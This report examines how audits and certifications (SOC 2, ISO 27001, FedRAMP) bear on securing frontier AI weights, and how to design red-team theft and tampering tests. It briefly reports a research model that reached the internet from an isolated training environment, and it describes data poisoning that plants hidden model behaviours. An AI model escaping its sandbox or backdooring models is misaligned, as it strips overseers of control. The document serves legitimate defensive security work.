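| SOC 2 Type 1 | Suitable design of the company's controls | Accounting firm | One date | No fixed amount |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Suitable design, and effective operation over time | Accounting firm | A past period, often a year | No fixed amount |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A management system for information security that meets the standard | Certification body | Usually three years, with yearly check-ups | None required by name |
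| FedRAMP | A cloud service that meets a set of controls from SP 800-53 | A government official, relying on an assessor's report | Open-ended, with continuing monitoring | Under the long-standing rules for Moderate and High, normally yearly |

The wording of a SOC 2 opinion is worth reading carefully. METR's auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the controls "were suitably designed" on 1 August 2025 to give reasonable assurance that METR would meet its commitments, provided that the controls operated effectively and AWS did its part. The auditor signed the opinion in December, four and a half months later. The opinion does not cover whether the controls operated effectively, and according to the report, people can circumvent any control. METR (2026) later disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by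 mistake.

A Type 2 opinion does not include the first of those conditions. The *2026 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2026) from QuesTek, which makes software for designing materials, covers the design and operating effectiveness of controls from 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026, so the auditor had to look at what happened over those twelve months.

More importantly for weights, under both types the company writes its own controls to meet general criteria supplied by the accountants' institute. METR's report sets out controls "specified by the service organization", meaning METR. A developer could therefore get a clean SOC 2 report without having two-person approval for weights, if the other access controls it described to the auditor met the criteria. The company also chooses which of five categories to include, and METR chose only security. The criteria do not set an amount of penetration testing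 either. METR's report lists regular tests of its production environment as one of METR's own commitments, and another company could commit to less.

ISO/IEC 27001 audits examine individual controls less directly. The certification body checks that the company has an orderly way to identify risks, choose controls and correct failures. The certificate can define its scope precisely. For example, Schellman, an American certification body, issued the telecoms company Lumen a certificate that covers only the management system behind a few named services, at locations that fill seven pages. The certificate also cites version 20.0 of Lumen's statement of applicability, the document in which a company lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it left others out. Someone who reads only the certificate therefore does not learn what the controls are.

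FedRAMP is the closest match to the lists in the previous section because its controls come from the same NIST catalogue. However, its Low, Moderate and High tiers depend on how much harm would result if the government's data leaked or became unavailable. An agency that uses a chatbot for routine paperwork might need only the Moderate tier, even if the chatbot's model weights are the developer's most valuable file.

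Certification schemes written for AI developers might not require attack tests either. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three possible schemes, and only the one that would be legally enforced by government includes independent penetration testing. The other two, an extension of FedRAMP and an industry-run certificate, would rely on incident reports, vulnerability scans and periodic third-party audits.

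### What the developers hold

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight enterprise products. Six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding assistant Codex, are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard. The other two, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, are each in scope for two of the three. OpenAI also has government versions of ChatGPT and the API, which are both at FedRAMP Low and Moderate but not at High, the tier that RAND's 2024 list for SL4 calls for.

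According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The previous report's period ended on 30 June 2025, so there is no gap between them. It is worth asking for the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate itself, because OpenAI's public accounts of what it covers differ. The announcement of the certificate names three services (the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu), whereas the portal's July list has at least six products in scope. OpenAI may well have extended the certificate in between, but a customer who cares about Codex should check that the certificate names it.

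OpenAI's public descriptions of scope list only products and do not mention training clusters, stored checkpoints or unreleased models. OpenAI needs the weights to run ChatGPT, so the audited systems presumably hold or connect to some copies. It is less clear whether the audit covers training. METR's report excludes whatever supports its service only indirectly, and a developer that drew its boundary the same way could leave out the cluster where it trains its next model. OpenAI's full SOC 2 report, which authenticated users of the portal can request, should show where its boundary lies.

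Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, but not FedRAMP, for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. Schellman issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That standard covers how a company manages the development and use of AI, so the certificate is weak evidence about the security of weights. Public registers are incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes only ISO/IEC 42001, so someone who relied on it would miss SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, which bear more directly on security.

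Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub that "two-party controls", checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication protect its models. It also says that independent assessors evaluate its security measures, but it does not say whether they tested these controls. A customer with access to Anthropic's SOC 2 Type 2 report could check whether it covers them, which systems they applied to and how the auditor tested them.

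Google's security is harder to assess from outside because Google trains and serves its Gemini models on its own infrastructure. For years, Google Cloud has held SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and FedRAMP authorisations for services it sells. These could cover buildings and networks that the security of the weights also depends on. But a certificate for a cloud service that runs Gemini for customers does not necessarily cover the internal systems where researchers train the next version, even if both are in the same data centre.

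These certificates cover what business customers mostly want to know, which is whether their own data is safe, and nothing here suggests that the companies are hiding anything. There is no comparably settled method for auditing the security of a developer's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance among AI security needs. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and helped design the interviews, a conflict the paper discloses. The ranking is still plausible, given how little the public scope statements reveal about weights.

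### Questions to ask of any certificate

A reader with a certificate in hand, and ideally the report behind it, can ask:

- Which systems does it name? Look for the training cluster, the weight storage, the backups and the research environments. If only a product appears, ask the company in writing whether the scope includes them.
- Which models does it cover? A developer may have released a new one, or moved its weights to a new site, since the auditor's visit.
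- Does it describe one day or a period, and how long ago did that end?
- Who wrote the controls? If the company did, read them before giving the auditor's approval any weight.
- What did the auditor leave to somebody else? For each supplier that holds weights or runs the buildings, ask for that supplier's report too.
- What went wrong? A SOC 2 Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results, including exceptions. Three missing approvals in a sample of fifty would matter a great deal here, even if the overall opinion is favourable.
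- Who signed it, and is it still in force? Schellman, for example, has a public directory where anyone can check a client's certification status.
- Did anyone try to steal the weights? If so, ask who they were, how long they had and where they started. If the only test was a scan of a public website for known flaws, the answer is no.

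## Whether organisations that pass audits resist attack

Researchers could test whether audits predict security by comparing how often attackers breach organisations that passed and organisations that did not. Outsiders can seldom do this, because companies publish little about their security failures. Mitch and colleagues compared US compliance schemes for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, but too little data was public for them to draw firm conclusions about which approach gave the best security.

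The remaining evidence is less direct and comes from other industries. Some of it is still informative, especially an experiment in which researchers knew exactly what was wrong with a system before submitting it for certification.

### Certifying a deliberately insecure shop

Businesses that handle payment cards must meet the card industry's Data Security Standard, which has 12 requirements divided into 79 more detailed items. Most online shops show their bank that they comply by filling in a questionnaire themselves and having a scanning company's software probe their website over the internet every quarter. An assessor visits only larger merchants, roughly those with more than a million card transactions a year.

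Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the industry's certification scans. They built a working online shop with 35 planted flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as administrators' passwords kept in plain text, which no outside scan can detect. Under the industry's rules, a shop had to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws to pass.

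The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the industry's approved list. After each company's first scan, they fixed only what the company required and ordered another scan. Once the shop passed, they counted how many of the 29 detectable flaws remained.

| Scanner | Approved | Flaws found at first | Flaws left when the shop passed | Left although the scanner had found them |
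|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (one shared system) | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six companies certified the test shop while it was sending login details over an unencrypted connection. None found the two planted flaws that let an attacker enter database commands through a login form, even though each scan sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests.

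The last column of the table is more troubling than the missed flaws. Every scanner detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The industry's guidelines treat this as an automatic failure, but only two of the six companies required a fix. Better software would catch more flaws, but it would not make companies require fixes. At least five of the six broke the guidelines by letting through flaws they had found.

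Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 live websites that take card payments, using a gentle scan for 17 of the flaws. They found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing. The most common such flaw, on 760 sites, was a failure to check scripts loaded from elsewhere, which an attacker would need some effort to exploit. The counts for all the flaws that the researchers rated highly severe add up to 334, so at most 28 per cent of the sites had one. The researchers did not see the sites' certificates, but assumed that the sites had passed their scans because banks require them to.

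The study therefore gives good evidence that an organisation can be certified without meeting the certificate's criteria, at least when certification rests on a remote scan. It did not examine on-site audits, the kind a frontier developer would get. Those don't guarantee safety either. In 2013, attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target, which had been marked as compliant. But one breach is weak evidence of how often compliant companies lose data, because nobody has counted the ones that didn't.

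### Attacks on organisations with established controls

In 2022, a red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked a large critical infrastructure organisation at its request. CISA (2023) described the organisation as having a "mature cyber posture", but the team still gained lasting access and moved between sites until it reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. According to CISA, requests for a second login factor kept the team out of one sensitive system, and the test period ended before it could complete its plan to get into another.

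A second case is more relevant, because US federal agencies take their controls from the same NIST catalogue as RAND's list for SL3. In 2023, CISA spent about five months attacking a large civilian agency without warning its defenders. CISA's team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. On a server behind it, the team found old backup files that anyone could read, containing a scrambled password for a privileged account. The team quickly cracked the password with a list of common words.

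The team could not get from there into the agency's Windows network because it lacked the right credentials. It tried phishing instead and succeeded with one employee. The team then found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. Two of the accounts had powerful administrator rights and passwords unchanged for over eight years. The team eventually controlled the entire Windows domain, which manages the network's accounts and machines. The defenders never noticed, even when a bug in the team's software sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon. At that rate, moving a one-terabyte weight file would take a thief 125 afternoons.

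These organisations had security programmes, which is a weaker condition than having just passed a thorough audit. CISA also publishes such accounts for their lessons, so we can't use them to estimate how often its teams fail. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports on an August advisory about two more critical infrastructure organisations.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers more systems in less detail. GAO read reports of security tests on weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers routinely found flaws that could have made a mission fail. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools, mostly without being noticed. According to Newser's summary of the review, one tester guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and two testers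 got into another system in an hour.

GAO also interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes, chosen for variety rather than to be representative. The officials GAO met believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. Auditors who rely on interviews, one of NIST's three assessment methods, can be misled in the same way, because an engineer can describe a control honestly and confidently and still be wrong about whether it works. The review is limited because developers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service, and the tests, which did not reflect the full range of threats, probably missed others.

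### Certified firms and insurance claims

Data on large numbers of ordinary firms could provide evidence in favour of certificates. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, certifies that an organisation has five basic kinds of protection, including firewalls, prompt software updates and defences against malware. Insurers can compare how often certified and uncertified customers make claims.

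If certified firms claim on their insurance less often, the certificate may not be the reason. Careful firms are more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would probably have fewer incidents even without one. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers. Half are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year, and half are careless and have a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the careful firms and 20 per cent of the careless ones get certified, and that the certificate prevents no claims.

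| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 4,000 | 1,000 | 40 + 50 = 90 | 1.8% |
| Not certified | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10 + 200 = 210 | 4.2% |

The certified firms make 57 per cent fewer claims, although the certificate did not reduce claims at any of them. To isolate its effect, a researcher would need firms that got certified for a reason unrelated to how careful they are, perhaps because one large customer suddenly demanded it.

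In this example, the certificate helps a customer judge which of two suppliers is safer. But if a government made the certificate compulsory, the total number of claims would stay the same. Every firm would have the certificate, and the claim rate among certified firms would rise to 3 per cent.

Insurance data would also be weak evidence about weight theft. Firms claim for incidents they notice and that cost them money, such as a ransomware attack. A developer whose weights have been copied still has its own copy and may never notice the theft. Most insured firms also face opportunistic criminals, so a developer could not use a low claim rate to predict how it would fare against a state.

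### Where the inference breaks

Some attacks succeed outside the scope of an audit. According to Mitch and colleagues, the US health department's inspector general concluded in 2024 that audits under HIPAA, the health privacy law, were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records. The federal agency that CISA attacked had a similar gap. Its identity management system blocked several common ways of reusing stolen credentials, so an auditor who tried them on an enrolled account would have recorded a pass. CISA's team used accounts that were not enrolled in the system.

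The agency's network also trusted the networks of other agencies, and the team used this to reach a machine at one of them. CISA notes that audits rarely identify or test such routes, partly because different organisations own the networks and legal agreements hinder the work. Audits could also miss such routes to an AI developer that rents its computers, because the cloud company's auditor has no reason to ask which customers' machines hold weights.

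A control can also create a new weakness if the organisation sets it up badly. The agency ran a security scanner that regularly logged in to its servers to look for flaws. Because of the way the scanner called an administrator command, the red team could substitute its own program and capture the scanner's password, which gave the team unrestricted access to one section of the network. An auditor checking for regular vulnerability scanning would have marked that control as met. WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) summarises another CISA test, in which the red team got in through a remote-control page left over from a third party's earlier security assessment.

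A system can be insecure even when each of its controls works. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve any access to its weight storage. It also copies that storage to a second site every night, and one backup administrator can restore the copy alone in an emergency. One auditor could correctly pass the approval rule, and another could correctly pass the backups because they restore properly. But the administrator can restore the weights to a machine he controls without anyone's approval. To find this attack path, someone has to start from the weights and work out who could reach them by any route.

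Finally, an attacker can use a method that is not on the list. GAO gives the example of a firewall that blocks traffic from a particular country, which attackers get around by appearing to be somewhere else. No list can cover every such method. Lists also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants for more than a decade, and some of the companies it covered told reviewers that it was no longer relevant to them. Even current lists omit some threats by design. RAND built its SL3 set around criminal gangs and insiders, so a developer that meets all of it could still be open to attacks that only a state would attempt.

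### When several layers fail together

RAND's 2024 lists include two security layers at SL3 and eight at SL5. The extra layers help more if they fail for separate reasons.

Suppose a developer has three layers, and each fails against 10 per cent of attacks. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail against the same attack is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose the layers share a weakness, such as an administrator account that can switch off all three. Attackers get hold of this account 5 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the layers fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is now

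0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1 per cent.

This is about 51 times as high as the first figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared account. More layers barely help:

| Layers | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 5.0% |

In this version, the shared weakness adds to each layer's ordinary failures, raising its overall failure rate from 10 to 14.5 per cent. Even if each layer's total failure rate stayed at 10 per cent, with the shared weakness causing half of those failures, the chance that all three fail together would still be 5.01 per cent.

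Auditing controls one by one can mislead because it does not show whether they fail together. Suppose three layers each fail against 10 per cent of attacks. All three would fail together once in a thousand attacks if they were independent, but could do so once in twenty if they were not. An auditor who measured each layer separately would find the same 10 per cent failure rate in both cases. To tell them apart, she would have to look for what the layers share, such as an administrator, a supplier, a login system or a piece of software.

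These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real values for a frontier developer. But shared weaknesses of this kind do exist. At the federal agency, the scanner account's password worked on every server in that section of the network, including some where the password the team had stolen earlier no longer worked.

### A test suite that skips the hardware

A certificate can also rest on automated checks that test something narrower than its name suggests. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who let customers run a model on the customers' own machines. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the weights are encrypted, and a customer's machine that requests the key must send signed evidence, produced by its chips, of its hardware and running software. A program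 called a key broker checks the signatures, confirms that the evidence is fresh and not revoked, and compares it with the developer's conditions. The broker withholds the key if any check fails.

OPAQUE also published a suite of 91 checks for software that follows the standard. The checks use made-up substitutes for the chip makers' signing authorities and skip the cryptographic verification of the graphics processor (GPU). Passing them confirms that the software's logic is right but provides no evidence that a particular machine would protect the weights. Someone could presumably pass all 91 checks on a laptop without the required hardware.

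OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers with the relevant protections. A developer who wants the same assurance has to run a separate test on the machine it plans to use. Even after that test, an attacker who has physically extracted a signing key from a chip can produce valid signatures that the broker can't distinguish from the chip's own. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, as OPAQUE acknowledges.

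A developer could truthfully write "passes all 91 conformance checks" on a security page, and many readers would assume the weights were safe on the customer's hardware. An assessor should ask for the hardware test result and the machine's model, and ask what prevents anyone from opening its case.

### Who pays the assessor

In most commercial schemes, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. This can influence results even when no one is corrupt. Audits involve many borderline judgements, such as whether two missing approvals count as a failure of the control, and an assessor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to settle them in the client's favour.

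In the scanning study, Rahaman and colleagues had to fix 21 flaws to satisfy Scanner 2, which cost $2,190 a year, but only ten to satisfy Scanner 4, which was also on the approved list and cost $495. A company that wanted only the certificate could therefore save money and work by choosing Scanner 4. Price was not a reliable sign of rigour, because Scanner 1 cost $2,995 and used the same scanning system as Scanner 4. The researchers did not investigate why scanning companies let known flaws through. Either commercial pressure or careless software settings would explain it.

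The pressure on assessors to pass their clients could be stronger when those clients are AI developers, because there are so few of them. An assessor that specialises in frontier models might have only a handful of possible clients, and losing one could remove a large share of its income. But a theft soon after a clean audit would badly damage the assessor's reputation, and outsiders can easily keep track of so few certificates. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

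A government or a group of large customers could reduce the pressure on assessors to please developers by choosing the assessor and paying from a common fund. They could also test the assessors. For example, someone at the developer might hide a dummy checkpoint on a research server without telling the audit team, then check whether the team's inventory of copies includes it. The hiding place has to be a surprise, because assessors can pass a standard test and still miss problems elsewhere. Scanning companies have to pass an evaluation on a test site to join the card industry's approved list, yet the approved scanners still passed the researchers' shop with 7 to 18 detectable flaws.

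### What controls do well

Defenders of controls can point out that most of the failures above were missing controls. At the federal agency, the red team used an unpatched server, readable backups, a plain-text list of passwords and accounts with passwords more than eight years old. A careful auditor looks for all of these. On this view, CISA's report shows what happens when nobody enforces the required controls, and the remedy is a better audit.

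Some controls in the same reports did work. The second login factor kept CISA's team out of a sensitive system in 2022. At the federal agency, the team could not cross from one part of the network to the other until an employee fell for a phishing email. In the study of scanners, the certified shop was still safer than the original. The strictest company's requirements removed 22 of the 29 detectable flaws, and the most lenient company's removed four.

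Basic controls matter most against common attacks. RAND's experts gave even an amateur a 40 to 60 per cent chance of making progress with a flaw for which a patch already exists. A developer that installs patches promptly removes most of that chance for all attackers. An unknown third party exploited the same flaw in the agency's web server that CISA's team used. Once the easy routes are closed, an attacker has to spend more time or money, and a skilled red team can look for subtle weaknesses instead of reporting old passwords.

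Lists of controls also make companies easier to compare. If two developers are assessed against RAND's 262 controls, a customer can see that only one requires two-person approval. Two red-team reports are harder to compare, because the teams may have differed in skill, time and starting access. Mitch and colleagues argue that a common standard can also make firms more willing to spend on security, if they trust that their rivals must meet it too. This works only if the list is the same for everyone, whereas the controls in a SOC 2 report vary by company.

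The strongest argument for requiring controls is that some attacks develop too slowly for a red team to reproduce in a few weeks or months. A foreign intelligence service might place an engineer at a developer and wait three years before asking for anything, or tamper with a chip during manufacture, long before the developer buys it. To guard against these attacks, a developer can vet its staff, require a second person for every operation on the weights, and buy critical equipment from more than one supplier. An auditor can check that it does so.

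Nobody can run a realistic test of a three-year infiltration, so nobody has measured how much vetting reduces the chance that one succeeds. For threats like this, an auditor can certify only that the developer took the precautions experts recommend.

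## Planning and running an attack test

A hired team can imitate many quicker attacks, but it cannot spend three years inside a company. Banks in Britain and the European Union already hire teams to attack them, under schemes with rules for who plans the attack, who knows about it and what happens to the findings. A frontier developer can use most of the same procedure.

### How banks do it

The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. A bank hires threat intelligence specialists to study which groups would attack it and how. It also hires testers, who then attack its live systems in the same way. Supervisors follow the test from planning to repairs. In 2018, the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), for national authorities to adopt.

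The EU has since made such tests compulsory for some financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Authorities choose the firms, which must normally be tested at least once every three years. The testers attack the live systems behind several or all of a firm's critical functions, and the detailed rules require the attack phase to last at least twelve weeks. Live systems make a better test because a clean copy would probably lack the kind of old accounts and forgotten files that helped CISA's team take over the federal agency's network.

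Afterwards, the bank and its outside testers give the authority a summary of the findings, a plan for repairs and documents showing that they followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation that the test met DORA's requirements. Authorities in other EU countries can rely on it, so a bank that operates in several countries should not need a separate test in each.

A bank can receive the attestation whether the testers took over its payment system in the second week or got nowhere. It can also receive one before finishing its repairs, because the authority only needs an agreed plan. The European Central Bank describes TIBER-EU tests as having no pass or fail. This is sensible for supervisors, since a bank that could fail would want a narrow scope and gentle testers. But a customer who asks whether model weights are safe needs the result, so a certificate for weights would also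 have to state who attacked, what help they had and how far they got.

### Choosing a goal and an adversary

A good goal for a weight test is to move a dummy weight file from the developer's storage to an outside server that the testers control. This is better than "find weaknesses", because almost any team will find some. The developer can add intermediate goals, such as reading part of the file, obtaining its decryption key and copying the file to another internal machine. If the testers reach all of these but can't move the file to the outside server, the developer has much more to repair than if the testers never got past the login page.

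The developer also decides which class of attacker the testers should imitate. In RAND's scheme, an OC3 gang has ten experienced professionals for several months, which is about 170 person-weeks if that means four months. Three testers hired for six weeks have 18 person-weeks, roughly a tenth as much. The developer can pay for more time or give the testers a head start, but it should call the exercise an OC3 test only if it states how it made up the difference.

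Threat intelligence specialists then turn the class into scenarios. They look at how thieves have recently attacked similar companies and what an outsider could learn about this one, such as leaked passwords or job adverts that name its software. DORA's detailed rules call for at least three scenarios. An AI developer might choose a gang that gets in through a cloud supplier, a researcher who wants to take a checkpoint to a rival, and a state that has obtained an administrator's login.

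Private specialists know little about state operations that never became public. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest that government teams, which can draw on secret intelligence, run test attacks on frontier developers, and they expect these tests to be better than commercial ones. But a successful test would show the government a working route to the weights, so the government and the developer would need to agree beforehand who may see the findings and how to store them.

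### Permission and secrecy

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries unless its owner agrees. A developer can authorise attacks on its own systems, but not on its cloud provider's machines or an employee's home router. Each owner has to give written permission. For banks, DORA brings technology suppliers into the test when the functions under attack depend on them.

The written rules should list the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use and the people who can stop the test. They should also state what the testers must never do, such as threaten employees, open customers' data, interrupt a training run or copy the real weights. A team that finds a route to the weights can record the file's name and size, stop and report the route, and the developer should count that as a successful theft.

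Only a small control team inside the company should know about the test. It might consist of the head of security, a lawyer and an executive who can stop the test. If the people who watch for intruders know an attack is coming, they will watch more closely than usual, and the company will learn little about how quickly they normally react.

Because of this secrecy, the control team must have a way to tell the testers from real criminals. The testers therefore log every action with its exact time. When the defenders report something suspicious, the control team checks the log. If the testers didn't do it, the exercise stops and the company deals with a real intrusion. This can happen, as it did at the federal agency, where an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw as CISA's team.

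### Where the testers start

| Starting position | What the testers receive | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Only what is public | Whether staff and outer defences resist strangers |
| Supplier | The access of a real contractor or technician | Whether a thief could reach the weights through another company |
| Employee | A laptop and an ordinary researcher's account | Whether one dishonest or deceived employee is enough |

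Most developers would learn more by assuming that an attacker has already deceived staff and starting the testers with an employee's account. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers more than an 80 per cent chance of deceiving staff. Starting the testers as outsiders looks the most realistic, but it can use up the budget before they get near the weights.

Testers may still get stuck. In bank tests, the control team can then give them a "leg-up", such as a password, so that they can try the defences further in. The report has to record each leg-up, because a system is much less secure if testers can copy the file unaided than if they first need to be given an administrator's password.

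### The dummy weight file

The control team should store the dummy weights with the same encryption, access rules and monitoring as real weights, and list them in the company's inventory as an ordinary checkpoint. They can be random numbers, so the company loses nothing valuable if the testers mishandle them.

The size of the dummy file affects what the test can show. Sending a one-gigabyte file out over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take 80 seconds, while a one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours. A test with the small file would therefore give the defenders almost no time to react, and it would not show whether a cap on outgoing data works. The control team could also leave a second dummy on an old research server to represent a neglected copy of the weights.

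### Measuring detection

During the attack, the control team records when monitoring first raises an alert, when a person starts to look at it, and when the defenders cut off the attackers' access. It compares these with the time at which the file left. An invented example shows why one number is not enough:

| Event | Time since the testers first logged in |
|---|---|
| Testers copy a key from a shared server | 3 days |
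| Monitoring raises an alert | 3 days, 20 minutes |
| Testers start sending the dummy file out | 4 days |
| The whole file has left | 4 days, 22 hours |
| An analyst opens the alert | 5 days, 1 hour |
| Defenders close the account | 5 days, 3 hours |

The developer could truthfully claim to have detected the theft of the key within 20 minutes, yet the thieves would have the weights.

A real incident at OpenAI had a similar gap. On 20 September 2026, a research model found limited access to the internet from an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the automatic stop did not work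 as planned, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. The model was looking for an answer to its task and did not steal weights. But a thief with a one-gigabit connection could send out a terabyte in 2.2 hours, less time than staff took to stop the run.

### Repairing and trying again

After the attack, the testers and defenders should go through it together, step by step. This is called purple-teaming because it combines the red team of attackers with the blue team of defenders. The defenders learn which of their alarms should have sounded, and they can change a setting and have the testers repeat the step immediately. DORA's detailed rules require banks to hold such an exercise.

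Gekker and colleagues suggest deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for other high-priority ones, followed by a retest. The retest should include variations on the original attack. For example, if the testers used a backup administrator's account and the company only changed that person's password, the old login would fail, but the attack would still work from any other backup administrator's account. Sometimes several findings have one cause, such as a backup system that lets any administrator restore the weights single-handedly, and the company has to redesign the system. The report should also list weaknesses that the testers noticed but didn't have time to exploit, since a patient thief could take longer.

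### Testing for tampering

A theft test ends when a file gets out. In a tampering test, the testers plant a harmless change, and the control team records whether anyone notices it, how long that takes and which check reveals it. The developer sets a time limit beforehand, perhaps 90 days, and records a failure if nobody has noticed the change by then.

The testers can plant changes in several places:

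- **The weights.** They alter a few numbers in a stored copy of the dummy file. Before loading a file, the company's software should compare its digital fingerprint with a signed record, so a working check will reject the altered copy within minutes of someone trying to use it.
- **The training code.** They try to add a line that does nothing important, without a second person's approval.
- **The training data.** They insert documents that contain an invented, harmless phrase.

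Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider poisoned training data the main way to tamper with a model, so a test that covers only the weight file would leave out the most likely attack, which is also the hardest to notice. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If 250 of a developer's billion training documents were malicious and staff read 100,000 at random, they would expect to see 250 × 100,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.025 malicious documents, so the chance of seeing even one would be about 2.5 per cent. The developer therefore needs automatic filters and records of where its data came from, and the testers should check whether those work.

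Whether the developer notices the change before training starts can matter more than how many days detection takes. If training starts on day 5 and staff find the planted documents on day 20, the model will already have learned from them. The testers should therefore use data for a small experimental model and give the control team a sealed list of every change, so that none of the changes end up in a product.

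A developer could also test the people who examine finished models. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should reveal most sabotage, but a subverted model may behave normally until it meets a certain phrase. To test whether examiners can detect subversion, the developer could train two small models and give one a harmless secret habit, such as mentioning tulips whenever a prompt contains a made-up word. The examiners receive both models without knowing which has the habit. The clean model is included to catch false alarms, because examiners who flag both models have not shown that they can detect the habit.

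Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise such exercises on a larger scale. Intelligence agencies would attack the developers' infrastructure, while private security companies would try to poison frontier models. This would be much closer to a real attack than a test on two small models, but the companies would need a way to keep the poisoned versions away from users.

### What a hired team cannot reproduce

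Gekker and colleagues found that companies can generally buy tests against OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. A generous commercial test might employ ten people for six months, or five person-years. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people working for three years would use 3,000 person-years, 600 times as many, and could spend up to $1 billion.

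More testers would not close the whole gap. A state can wait years for an employee to be promoted, bribe or blackmail someone, or alter equipment on its way to the data centre. A private company can't lawfully do most of this. It can, however, assume that a state has already succeeded and start the testers from there:

| What the state has | What the control team can give the testers | What remains untested |
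|---|---|---|
| A software flaw nobody else knows | Control of one machine, as if they had used such a flaw | How many of these flaws exist |
| A recruited employee | A cooperating employee who follows their instructions | Whether vetting or colleagues would have exposed a real recruit |
| Altered hardware | A prepared device already inside the building | Whether inspectors would have found expert alterations |
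| Years of preparation | An old, trusted account and full design documents | Whether anyone would have noticed something in those years |

If the testers in such a test still cannot get the weights out with an insider's help and control of one machine, the developer has useful evidence about the inner defences that an outsider's test would not have given. But the result does not measure how hard it would be for a state to get that help and control. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, counts insiders, suppliers and physical intrusion among the expected routes of attack, so a developer that aims for SL5 would need to give its testers some access by each route.

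### The proposed specifications

According to Gekker and colleagues, top-level tests have no standard that applies across organisations and is matched to different classes of attacker. Developers therefore cannot reliably show outsiders how they would fare against OC5. For example, two companies can both report an "elite red-team test" even if one paid for four people and the other for forty.

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed that someone write such a standard, and their contributors ranked this second for cost-effectiveness among the needs they considered. The standard would cover attackers from OC3 to OC5. For each class, it would state:

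- how many person-years of expert work and how much money the test needs;
- which skills the team must have, including knowledge of AI training systems as well as ordinary hacking;
- what the testers may do, such as run malicious code, deceive staff, enter buildings and simulate the recruitment of an employee;
- what access they start with, and whether the company's defenders may know about the test;
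- how quickly the company must repair what they find, and how the testers check the repairs.

For OC5, the testers would receive insiders' credentials, network access to simulate what an attacker could gain by exploiting unknown flaws, access to buildings and detailed knowledge of the system. They would also test whether a thief could take over the developer's own AI tools and use them to speed up the attack. The proposal includes approving testing companies in advance and paying them in a way that rewards thorough work, because a fixed fee doesn't pay a team more for additional findings.

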